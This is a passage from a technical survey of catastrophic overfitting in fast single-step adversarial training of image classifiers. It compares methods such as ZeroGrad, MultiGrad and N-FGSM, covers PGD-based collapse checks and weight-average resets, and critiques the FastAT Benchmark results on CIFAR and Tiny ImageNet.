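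| 10/255 | 79.91% | 37.58% | 78.73% | 40.11% |
| 12/255 | 78.11% | 27.41% | 75.28% | 33.87% |
| 14/255 | 75.66% | 21.29% | 80.94% | 9.55% ± 13.5 |
| 16/255 | 75.42% | 13.06% | 71.42% | 16.35% ± 11.57 |

ZeroGrad never collapses in these runs, but its robust accuracy falls from 47.08% at 8/255 to 13.06% at 16/255, less than half of N-FGSM's at the larger budget. Its clean accuracy stays high, 12 points above N-FGSM's, which suggests that the training attack had become too weak. Tests at 8/255 support this, because the networks trained at 16/255 had slightly lower robust accuracy than those trained at 8/255 (45.63% against 47.08%), so ZeroGrad gained nothing from the larger training budget.

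MultiGrad is the more robust of the two up to 12/255 and then becomes unreliable. Its mean and deviation at 14/255 match what one surviving run and two collapsed runs would give. Its 16.35% accuracy at 16/255 may be too high. When de Jorge and colleagues tested networks trained at 16/255 against perturbations of only 8/255, MultiGrad's accuracy was 0.00%. The clean accuracies are identical, so these are probably the same networks, and an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can use any perturbation that fits within 8/255. If the 0.00% is correct, all three runs had collapsed, and the attack behind the 16.35% missed perturbations that would have worked.

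MultiGrad collapses sooner in other settings. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy averaged 4.46% at 12/255. With PreActResNet18 on SVHN, it averaged 28.1% at 6/255 and 11.49% at 8/255, with deviations of more than 16 points. Golgooni and colleagues reported 43.66% on SVHN at 8/255, but they used the best checkpoint, which would hide a later collapse.

MultiGrad uses three pairs of forward and backward passes for the attack and one for the weight update, so it takes twice as much computation as FGSM or ZeroGrad.

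### Choosing the quantile

A higher quantile q makes ZeroGrad more stable but weakens its attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 48.00% to 45.98% and raised clean accuracy from 81.27% to 82.28%. The best value is therefore the lowest one that still prevents collapse, which leaves little margin if the dataset, network or schedule changes.

Golgooni and colleagues had to raise q above 0.35 in several cases. They needed 0.45 for WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, and for PreActResNet18 when training lasted about 100 epochs instead of 52. At ε = 16/255, they raised q to 0.6, shortened the step to 1.5ε, and reached 19.29% robust accuracy. Taking two ZeroGrad steps instead of one raised this to about 28%, close to GradAlign's published result, but required the extra computation of a multi-step attack.

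Their rule of thumb is to estimate how much of a typical image is irrelevant to its label. They hypothesize that SVHN needs q = 0.7 because its house-number photographs contain a lot of background. *SORA* offers another reason why one value does not carry over to other settings. The threshold at which a step backfires depends on the size of the gradients and the curvature, and both vary with the dataset, network and stage of training.

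MultiGrad does not use a fixed quantile, and the share of pixels it skips adjusts during training. It changes every other pixel by 8 levels, so the drop in its average perturbation from 7.15 levels in epoch 2 to 6.13 in epoch 52 means that the skipped share grew from about 11% to 23%. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 47.85% and 48.31% with two to five starts, but this adjustment is not always enough, because MultiGrad collapsed at larger budgets.

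Golgooni and colleagues also suggest adjusting ZeroGrad's q during training. They start with a low q and save checkpoints. After a collapse, they return to the epoch just before it and continue with a higher q. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raising q from 0.25 to 0.45 this way allowed 100 epochs of training. The best robust accuracy was 42.27%, about five points below the 30-epoch run with q fixed at 0.35.

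## Checking for collapse with PGD, then stopping, switching or resetting

Golgooni and colleagues have to detect a collapse before they can return to the preceding epoch and raise ZeroGrad's quantile. Accuracy on FGSM images rises during a collapse, so the training program has to measure accuracy on PGD images from time to time. This check can run alongside any single-step method. When accuracy on PGD images falls, the program can stop training, train on PGD images for a while, or reset the weights to an average of their earlier values.

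| Response | When the check runs | What it measures | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | after each epoch | PGD-5 on one training batch | a sudden drop | end training and keep earlier weights |
| Switch | every 20 batches | PGD on one validation batch | more than 10 points below the previous check | train on PGD-10 images for 20 batches |
| Reset | after each epoch | PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images | more than 8 points below the best check so far | replace the weights with their running average |

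### Stopping at the first drop

Wong and colleagues check one batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch, using five PGD steps from a single starting point. They stop training when robust accuracy suddenly drops, but give no numerical threshold. Training images are good enough because a collapsed network fails on them too. A single batch is enough because a collapse takes robust accuracy to nearly zero, while the standard error on 128 images is about 4 points if the true accuracy is 40%.

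The PGD check needs five pairs of forward and backward passes, while an epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 needs about 780, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation. The program also has to keep a copy of the weights from the previous check, because the network has already collapsed by the time the drop in PGD accuracy appears.

In *Fast FGSM*, the code released with their paper, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2019) recommend early stopping as a remedy for every cause of collapse they had found, including overly large steps and long training at very small learning rates. Early stopping only partly rescues such runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM from zero to 38.86%, and that of RS-FGSM with a step of 16/255 from zero to 40.38%. Both are well below the 46.06% that RS-FGSM reached with its usual step.

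### Why a stopped network is undertrained

Both stopped networks had a clean accuracy of about 71%, compared with 83.81% for the run that finished, because they had not trained for long enough. The plain FGSM run stopped after 7.9 minutes instead of 12.4, when the learning rate was still more than half its peak. Networks usually improve a lot once the learning rate becomes small, and a run that stops early misses this phase.

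Stopping at collapse loses more robust accuracy when the learning rate drops late. In Jia and colleagues' 110-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, RS-FGSM collapsed 26 epochs before the learning rate was due to drop. Its last checkpoint had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best had 73.81% clean accuracy and 37.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.68% under AutoAttack for multi-step training. On CIFAR-100, the best RS-FGSM checkpoint had 18.29% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.48% for multi-step training.

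Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, found that when training is stopped at collapse, the quality of the network depends on when the collapse occurs. They trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using RS-FGSM with 25 random seeds, and stopped each run when it collapsed. The schedule lasted 100 epochs, with the learning rate falling to a tenth at epoch 50 and again at epoch 75. Every run had collapsed by epoch 70. Runs that collapsed before epoch 50 were worse than the usual 30-epoch RS-FGSM run, while those that collapsed after the first learning-rate drop were consistently better.

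A weak training attack also limits the robust accuracy that early stopping can reach. At a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.24% robust accuracy from RS-FGSM with early stopping, but 30.65% from PGD-10 training.

### Switching to PGD for a few batches

Li and colleagues looked for a way to continue training through a collapse. They measured two 30-epoch RS-FGSM runs every ten batches instead of once per epoch. One run collapsed at about epoch 26 and never recovered. The other looked stable at the end of every epoch, but it had also suddenly lost robust accuracy and regained it within a few batches. They concluded that RS-FGSM succeeds because it can recover from collapse, and that its random start sometimes restores a useful attack direction after the ordinary gradient no longer provides one.

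They then removed the random start and trained on PGD images for a few batches after each collapse. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time, whereas ordinary RS-FGSM collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches on the same schedule. Collapses were much rarer with both the random start and the PGD batches. Recovery can therefore replace the random start, but only two runs were measured closely, which is weak evidence that all successful RS-FGSM training works this way.

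Their method measures the network's robust accuracy on a random validation batch every 20 batches. If it has dropped by more than 10 points since the previous check, the next 20 batches use 10-step PGD. Otherwise, they use RS-FGSM. The threshold is 5 points for CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower.

Suppose successive checks give robust accuracies of 45%, 44% and 12%. The last drop is 32 points, so the program switches to PGD. If the next check gives 38%, it returns to RS-FGSM. But the published rule would also return to RS-FGSM if the next check gave 10%, because that is a drop of only two points. A safer version would keep using PGD until robust accuracy is close to its level before the 32-point drop.

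The threshold is also close to the noise in the measurement. If each validation batch has 128 images, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 6 points, and a drop of more than 10 points happens by chance about once in 20 checks. A false alarm only slows down 20 batches.

Li and colleagues state that an epoch takes as long as with RS-FGSM, but counting passes suggests some overhead. Twenty batches of RS-FGSM need 40 pairs of forward and backward passes, and a ten-step PGD check on one batch adds ten more, so the total rises by a quarter even if the program never switches.

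The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and training times in minutes. All runs except the 30-epoch RS-FGSM ones use the longer schedule and stop early to limit robust overfitting.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, 30 epochs | 46.14% (12) | 46.36% (82) | 27.50% (104) | 19.96% (195) |
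| Switching | 48.43% (28) | 51.01% (143) | 28.61% (185) | 20.05% (331) |
| Switching, then PGD | 53.09% (41) | 55.13% (238) | 28.88% (257) | 21.82% (592) |
| PGD throughout | 51.74% (166) | 54.10% (998) | 26.60% (1,014) | 21.62% (2,100) |

Unlike stopping, switching lets training continue past the drop in the learning rate. The gain is clear on CIFAR-10 but negligible on Tiny ImageNet. N-FGSM later reached 48.12% on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18 in 30 epochs without checking for collapse, so switching is no longer needed to reach this level.

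The third row has a more impressive result. The program uses the switching method for 70 epochs at a budget of only 4/255, then trains on PGD images at 8/255 for fewer than ten epochs. It slightly outperforms PGD training and takes about a quarter of the time. Part of the improvement comes from the smaller early budget, since PGD training with the same two budgets reached 52.14% on PreActResNet18.

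A network that seems to recover by training on PGD images might only have overfitted to PGD. To test for this, Li and colleagues attacked a network immediately after its recovery with PGD-50-10 and with FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Accuracy was nearly as high under FAB (38.68%) as under PGD-50-10 (39.41%), so the recovery was real.

### What happens to the weights

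In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan measured a collapse more closely. Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using the protocol with which Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare training methods. Every 100 batches, the program saved the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄, which it updates after each batch:

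w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Training collapsed on three seeds between epochs 19 and 21. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Weights saved every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

In the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell, the training attack began to fail, and the cosine between its direction and that of a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32. This warning period is shorter than an epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch will usually miss it.

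Images also became vulnerable in a fairly regular order, and a second run with another seed gave a similar one. Of the validation images on which the network initially resisted attacks, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images that the network had classified correctly by only a small margin. This agrees with the earlier finding that low-confidence images are the first to cause trouble when their perturbations are too large.

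Pan argues that training cannot reverse the collapse because the training loss barely changes. Pan tested this by moving the weights in a straight line from their average to their current values and recomputing the attack at each point. For the six pairs of weights saved after the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value along the line, mostly in about the last third. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end.

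A 7.5% change in the loss may matter more than it seems to. The protocol softens the labels so much that even perfect predictions have a loss of about 1.5, while uniform guessing gives 2.3, so 7.5% is roughly a sixth of the useful range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw accuracy on FGSM images double during a collapse, which should reduce the training loss noticeably. The loss may therefore change during a collapse and still be a poor guide to robustness.

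Pan explains the robustness of the weight average by assuming that the harmful movements are random and cancel out. This explanation works if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, but not if they wander away from it. If a random walk has an expected squared distance of σ²T from its starting point after T steps, the average of all its positions so far has an expected squared distance of about σ²T/3, so the average wanders away too.

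A simpler explanation is that the moving average lags behind the weights. After n batches, the new weights make up 1 − 0.9995ⁿ of the average. That is 3.7% after 75 batches, 17% after one epoch and 32% after two, so the average has hardly changed when the collapse is complete. A lag would also mean that the average can collapse later, and it often does. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of 11 cases and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine cases for which Pan could recover the curves.

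### Resetting to the weight average

The average is therefore a good place to return to, provided that the program acts quickly. Pan's reset rule, called a guard, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images.
2. Subtract this from the best value so far.
3. If the difference exceeds 8 points, replace the current weights with their moving average and continue training.
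4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow at most five resets in a run.

If the best value so far is 55%, for example, a reading of 48% has no effect, but a reading of 46% triggers a reset. Because the program compares each reading with the best one, several small declines can add up to a reset. In the switching method, a single decline would have to exceed the threshold to trigger a switch.

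The guard needs no extra passes under the benchmark protocol, which already runs this check to choose the final checkpoint. In a training program without the check, the guard would add about 10% to the compute needed for FGSM training.

Pan set the threshold at 8 points after comparing normal and collapsing runs. Over 600 epochs of normal training, robust accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best value. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below.

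A small change in the threshold can greatly change the final accuracy. In one comparison, two runs were identical through epoch 18. With a threshold of 8, the program reset the weights after the first abnormal epoch, and the final network had 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the program reset them one epoch later, when more of the collapsed weights had entered the average, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

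Setting the threshold too low does much less damage. With a threshold of 5, four runs ended with accuracy between 50.43% and 50.72%. With a threshold of 3, the program made two to five unnecessary resets per run, and accuracy was still between 49.90% and 50.54%. The main risk is that unnecessary resets use up the limit of five before a real collapse occurs.

Two further experiments suggest that the reset itself saves the run. Resetting the same seed at epoch 18 without any check gave 49.99%, while changing the loss after a failed check without resetting the weights gave 7.05%. Pulling the weights continuously toward their average was less reliable. The strength of the pull depended on how much the outputs disagreed, and with a gentle pull, one of five runs failed because the disagreement never became large enough. A pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training.

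### How far the evidence for resetting goes

The guard runs on top of Pan's base method, which, unlike ordinary FGSM training, computes the classification loss on clean images and uses the attacked images only in two regularizers. One penalises squared differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and the other is NuAT's nuclear-norm penalty. The method needs three forward passes per batch, and a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step training.

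Four guarded runs on CIFAR-10 finished without collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Without the guard, two of four runs collapsed and the other two averaged 50.67%. The high accuracy therefore comes from the regularizers, and the guard only prevents collapse.

The individual runs support the guard less strongly than the averages suggest. Without it, seeds 1 and 2 collapsed, ending at 7.57% and 7.48%. With it, seed 2 needed several resets (three according to the text, four according to a table) and ended at 50.61%. Seed 1 ended at 50.40% without any resets, so the guard cannot have saved it. Pan notes that adding measurements to the program changes its random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. The guard thus rescued only one of the four main runs, although it rescued a few more in the control experiments.

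Four runs without a collapse are also consistent with a wide range of collapse rates. If each run collapses with probability p, the chance that none of the four collapses is (1 − p)⁴. This falls to 5% when p is about 53%, so Pan gives 53% as the upper confidence limit, which is higher than the 50% collapse rate observed without the guard. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 runs without a collapse. The experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet do not narrow the range, because the guard never acted in the main runs on either dataset.

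Resetting also fails for plain FGSM, where the guarded run ended at 38.34%, about what the benchmark obtained by saving the best averaged network. With no limit on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan concludes that plain FGSM degrades the average along with the weights. However, the close measurements of the collapse also come from plain FGSM, and there the average stayed robust during the collapse. Resetting therefore requires both a robust average and a training method that can continue from it without soon collapsing again.

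### When a check misleads

A short PGD attack can miss a collapse. Pan found that a collapsed network had 86% accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps defeated it. The gradients near the image had become uninformative, and three short steps did not move far enough to find better ones. Wong and colleagues' five-step check worked in their experiments, but a ten-step check is less likely to miss a collapse.

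Even ten-step PGD can overstate robustness. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 at 16/255 with FGSM-MEP, which starts each step from earlier perturbations. After the network collapsed, its accuracy was 11.40% under PGD-10, 3.74% under PGD-50 and 0.08% under AutoAttack. The best PGD-10 accuracy had been 23.09%, so a rule based on the drop would have detected the collapse, while a rule that waited for PGD-10 accuracy to reach zero would have missed it.

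The PGD check can also select a checkpoint that fails against a stronger attack. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 experiments, ELLE, the regularizer that keeps the loss nearly linear, averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these AutoAttack figures. The program selected each checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so in one run it apparently kept a checkpoint with almost no robustness to AutoAttack.

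One of Pan's unguarded runs ended training with 59.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10, but its test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack. The guard could not have prevented this, because the check never showed a drop. Pan suggests that the network had memorized the validation distribution. However, it never trained on the validation images, and the two PGD figures come from different attacks as well as different images. Ten steps may have been too few, as in the FGSM-MEP example. Running PGD-50 on the validation images would distinguish between these explanations.

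Comparing the training attack's direction with PGD's helps detect collapse in some cases. Another collapsed network had 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 but 7.5% under AutoAttack, and the cosine between the two directions was only 0.055. In the run with 59.2%, the cosine was 0.854 and did not reveal the collapse. Clean accuracy was a better clue, at 92.6% compared with 79% to 81% in the guarded runs. No single low-compute check detected every collapse, so the network that is kept still needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

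### Repairing a collapsed network

If no checkpoint from before the collapse remains, further training can sometimes make the collapsed weights useful again. Zhao and colleagues borrowed methods for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular pattern in the input. In their view, a collapsed network treats the FGSM perturbation as a weak trigger and recognises its pattern instead of relying on the image. They fine-tuned the network on clean images for one epoch to break this association, then continued adversarial training.

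The table gives final accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with the number of stable runs out of three.

| Repair | RS-FGSM | FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) |
| Fine-tune all layers | 15.11% (3) | 20.15% (3) |
| Reinitialize the first layers, then fine-tune all layers | 15.28% (3) | 21.04% (3) |
| Reinitialize and freeze the first layers, then fine-tune the rest | 15.22% (3) | 20.78% (1) |
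| Linear probing, which tunes only some layers | 0.00% (0) | 20.75% (1) |

Fine-tuning every layer works about as well as reinitializing some of them first, and it is simpler. For RS-FGSM, it also works better than keeping the best checkpoint from before the collapse. That checkpoint had 12.63% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.69% clean accuracy, while the repaired network had 73.79% clean accuracy. However, N-FGSM reached 19.00% under AutoAttack at this budget with a similar network and no repair.

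Zhao and colleagues warn that collapse tends to return after fine-tuning, so the program has to keep checking and may need to repeat the repair. They suspect that a few unusually large weights are responsible for the trigger response, but Pan found that the damage was more widespread. When Pan restored only the fifth of a collapsed network's weight tensors that had changed most, validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. A program that has saved an earlier copy or a robust weight average should therefore restore all the weights, and fine-tune only when it has neither.

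## The methods compared under one training protocol

The scores in the earlier sections come from different networks, training schedules and attacks, so a gap of a point or two between papers is weak evidence that one method is better. Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase for the FastAT Benchmark, which removes most of these differences. The benchmark gives a clear ranking at a budget of 8/255, but its rule for choosing checkpoints hides many collapses.

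### The protocol

The network is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Each method runs with three random seeds and may not use extra or synthetic images.

Every run also uses weight averaging, with a decay rate of 0.9995, and label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.6. Pan and Yao argue that these additions favour no method because all methods are trained with them.

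Before training, the program sets aside 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny ImageNet). After each epoch it measures accuracy under PGD-10 on these images and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. For an accuracy near 54% on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to pick the best of several neighbouring epochs.

### Scores and costs on CIFAR-10

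The table covers ten of the 21 methods. LIET, which Chao Pan and colleagues published in 2025, is new here. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Method | What it changes | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | nothing | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 1.39 GB |
| RS-FGSM | random start inside the budget | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 GB |
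| N-FGSM | wider noise, no projection | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
| ZeroGrad | skips pixels with small gradients | 75.85% | 45.94% ± 2.19 | 1,924 | 1.39 GB |
| Kim and colleagues' search | tests points along the step | 84.80% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | start from earlier perturbations, plus a regularizer | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | start from a perturbation shared by many images | 80.61% | 49.44% ± 0.14 | 2,552 | 1.40 GB |
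| LIET | removes label information during training | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 GB |
| GradAlign | regularizer that aligns nearby gradients | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 GB |
| PGD training, weight-averaged | several gradient steps | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |

FGSM-PGI gains 2.1 points of robust accuracy over N-FGSM but takes about 36% longer to train. Weight-averaged PGD training adds another 0.6 points of robust accuracy and 2.6 points of clean accuracy, but takes 2.7 times as long as FGSM-PGI. GradAlign takes nearly three times as long as N-FGSM, and their robust accuracies differ by less than either method's standard deviation, so GradAlign is hard to justify here.

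LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 but 2,344 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images at the same size, so small differences in time mean little. For practical purposes, FGSM, RS-FGSM, N-FGSM and ZeroGrad therefore take the same time.

The choice of attack matters much more. Kim and colleagues' search scored 52.40% under PGD-10, about a point less than N-FGSM's 53.64%, but the gap was more than nine points under AutoAttack. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 may add to this discrepancy, because it favours networks whose robustness PGD-10 overstates.

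Pan and Yao state that every method includes weight averaging, but they also list PGD training without it. That version reached 44.33% under AutoAttack, less than N-FGSM with averaging. Their conclusion that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training is easy to support against this weaker baseline, but no single-step method in their paper beats PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, only LIET does, by 0.11 points.

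### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on the two harder datasets, with time and memory for Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 14.87% ± 3.77 | 8,109 | 4.56 GB |
| RS-FGSM | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 8,129 | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 8,163 | 4.56 GB |
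| ZeroGrad | 25.00% ± 0.14 | 18.15% ± 1.11 | 8,219 | 4.56 GB |
| Kim and colleagues' search | 18.83% ± 0.73 | 11.94% ± 0.12 | 9,459 | 4.58 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29% ± 0.16 | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 11,200 | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 25.84% ± 0.24 | 18.90% ± 0.28 | 10,994 | 4.58 GB |
| LIET | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 11,463 | 4.61 GB |
| GradAlign | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 35,944 | 6.76 GB |
| PGD training, weight-averaged | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 28,573 | 4.56 GB |

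On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needs four times as much memory as N-FGSM and gains less than a point of robust accuracy. Its two full-precision buffers for 98,000 training images take up 9.6 GB, about two thirds of the extra 14 GB. FGSM-UAP avoids nearly all of this by sharing perturbations between images. Its robust accuracy is about half a point below FGSM-PGI's on all three datasets and level with N-FGSM's on Tiny ImageNet.

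GradAlign took longer than PGD training on Tiny ImageNet and produced a less robust network. It took 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny ImageNet.

LIET has the highest robust accuracy of the single-step methods in this table, but its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) on CIFAR-100 is 50.47%, compared with 56.61% for FGSM-PGI and 57.62% for weight-averaged PGD training. A gain of a third of a point under AutoAttack would not justify losing six points of clean accuracy in most applications.

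### Collapses behind respectable scores

The benchmark keeps each method's checkpoint with the best PGD-10 score, which gives every method a form of early stopping. This is why plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10, even though all three of Chao Pan's runs for *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* collapsed under the same protocol. Weight averaging also helps, because the averaged model often stays robust after the trained model collapses.

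The FGSM row is therefore best read as a result for FGSM with early stopping and weight averaging. Its clean accuracy of 69.17% is close to the 71% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping FGSM training at the collapse. N-FGSM takes the same time and is ten points more robust, so early stopping still does not replace a better perturbation.

A collapse can also show up as a large spread between seeds. RS-FGSM's standard deviation is 5.33 points, probably because its runs collapsed at different times and the program saved some networks earlier in training than others. N-FGSM's robust accuracy varies little between seeds, but its clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.34 points, possibly because its saved checkpoints also come from different stages of training.

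Pan later used the benchmark's released training curves to count collapses, which the table of final scores does not show. A run counted as a collapse if its PGD-10 accuracy dropped by more than 30 points in one epoch and stayed below 10% for the next three, while its FGSM accuracy remained above 30%. Eleven CIFAR-10 runs met this definition, out of 63 in the benchmark. FGSM and RS-FGSM had only three runs each, so at least five collapses happened with other methods.

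At larger budgets, choosing the best checkpoint can make a failed method look competitive. The FGSM-MEP run at 16/255 in Zhao and colleagues' study of backdoors ended with almost no robustness to AutoAttack, but its best checkpoint reached 18.78%, close to the 19.00% that de Jorge and colleagues measured for N-FGSM. However, that checkpoint classified only 30.83% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 63.18% for N-FGSM.

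### How much the regularizer contributes

FGSM-PGI starts from earlier perturbations instead of noise, but it also penalises changes in the network's outputs, so its lead over N-FGSM does not show that earlier perturbations are a better start. In Jia and colleagues' ablation, most of the improvement came from the penalty. FGSM-UAP and LIET take almost as long as FGSM-PGI. Starting from a stored perturbation needs no extra passes, so these two methods probably add terms to the loss as well.

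Two other methods in the benchmark, FGSM-RS-CS and FGSM-MEP-CS, allow a more direct comparison. Both add a technique for smoother convergence, the first to RS-FGSM's random start and the second to FGSM-MEP's stored start. The random start was more robust on all three datasets: 48.64% against 45.35% on CIFAR-10, 26.20% against 24.86% on CIFAR-100, and 18.74% against 18.23% on Tiny ImageNet. It also needed less than a third of the memory on Tiny ImageNet. The stored start gave higher clean accuracy, so part of the difference may be a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

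With this technique, RS-FGSM trains as fast as N-FGSM and is 0.9 points more robust on CIFAR-10. NuAT also starts from random noise and reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10, the highest score of any single-step method in the benchmark. A single-step method can therefore reach 50% at this budget without a stored perturbation.

### The same methods under a simpler protocol

*SORA* contains a second large comparison, with three seeds per method. It trains for 30 epochs using Wong and colleagues' set-up, which has no weight averaging. The table shows its AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 next to the benchmark's, all at 8/255.

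| Method | Benchmark, ResNet-18 | *SORA*, ResNet-18 | *SORA*, WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 14.15% ± 20.01 | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 43.96% ± 0.31 | 45.26% ± 0.19 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% ± 2.19 | 42.61% ± 0.94 | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 42.49% ± 0.05 | 43.63% ± 0.34 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 18.60% ± 19.21 | 7.13% ± 3.58 |
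| PGD training | 50.49% ± 0.15 (weight-averaged) | 46.46% ± 0.17 | 47.17% ± 0.61 |

With ResNet-18, the methods that did not collapse score three to six points higher in the benchmark. That difference is larger than the gap between N-FGSM and FGSM-PGI, so comparing scores across the two protocols would be misleading. The difference is far larger for the methods that collapse. RS-FGSM's 14.15% is the average that one run at about 42.5% and two at zero would give, whereas the benchmark's checkpoint rule and weight averaging turn such runs into moderate scores. Weight averaging helps unstable methods most, which undercuts Pan and Yao's argument that an addition shared by all methods favours none of them.

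The benchmark also uses only 18-layer networks, and the ranking changes on a wider one. ZeroGrad is within about a point of N-FGSM on ResNet-18 but collapses on WideResNet-28. The SORA group kept ZeroGrad's quantile at 0.35, which had been too low for a similar network in Golgooni and colleagues' experiments, so a higher quantile might have prevented the collapse. By contrast, a small vision transformer needed no fix on CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM training reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 21.52% for N-FGSM and 22.21% for two-step PGD.

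Testing at a single perturbation budget also hides differences between methods. In the SORA group's runs with PreActResNet18, MultiGrad and N-FGSM perform almost equally at 8/255, but at 16/255 MultiGrad's accuracy under PGD-10 falls to 0.00%, while N-FGSM's is 29.23%. The FastAT Benchmark cannot measure this advantage of N-FGSM.

The benchmark also doesn't include images very different from ordinary photographs. N-FGSM did badly on PathMNIST in the SORA experiments, but well on TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells, where the FGSM step was only 3/255. With PreActResNet18, N-FGSM reached 48.15% accuracy on TissueMNIST under AutoAttack, half a percentage point below PGD-10 training, while RS-FGSM, ZeroGrad and ATAS were all near zero.

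### Rankings that differ from the original papers

Several methods rank differently in the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. Differences in training length, budget or checkpoint choice could explain most of these changes.

Kim and colleagues found their search slightly more robust than GradAlign, but in the benchmark GradAlign leads by almost ten points under AutoAttack. They trained for 200 epochs and tested the final networks, after robust overfitting had weakened both. The benchmark trains for half as long and keeps the best checkpoint, so GradAlign avoids that late decline. The search gains less from these changes because its short perturbations limit its robustness even in short runs.

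FGSM-PGI slightly outperformed multi-step training in Jia and colleagues' experiments. In the benchmark, it is 0.6 points behind PGD training with weight averaging but 5.6 points ahead of PGD training without it.

ZeroGrad matched GradAlign on CIFAR-10 in Golgooni and colleagues' 30-epoch runs, but in the benchmark it is two points behind and its results vary widely. ZeroGrad needs a higher quantile for runs as long as the benchmark's, so if Pan and Yao used the standard 0.35, some runs probably collapsed. On CIFAR-100, where the recommended quantile is already 0.45, ZeroGrad matches N-FGSM and its standard deviation is only 0.14 points.

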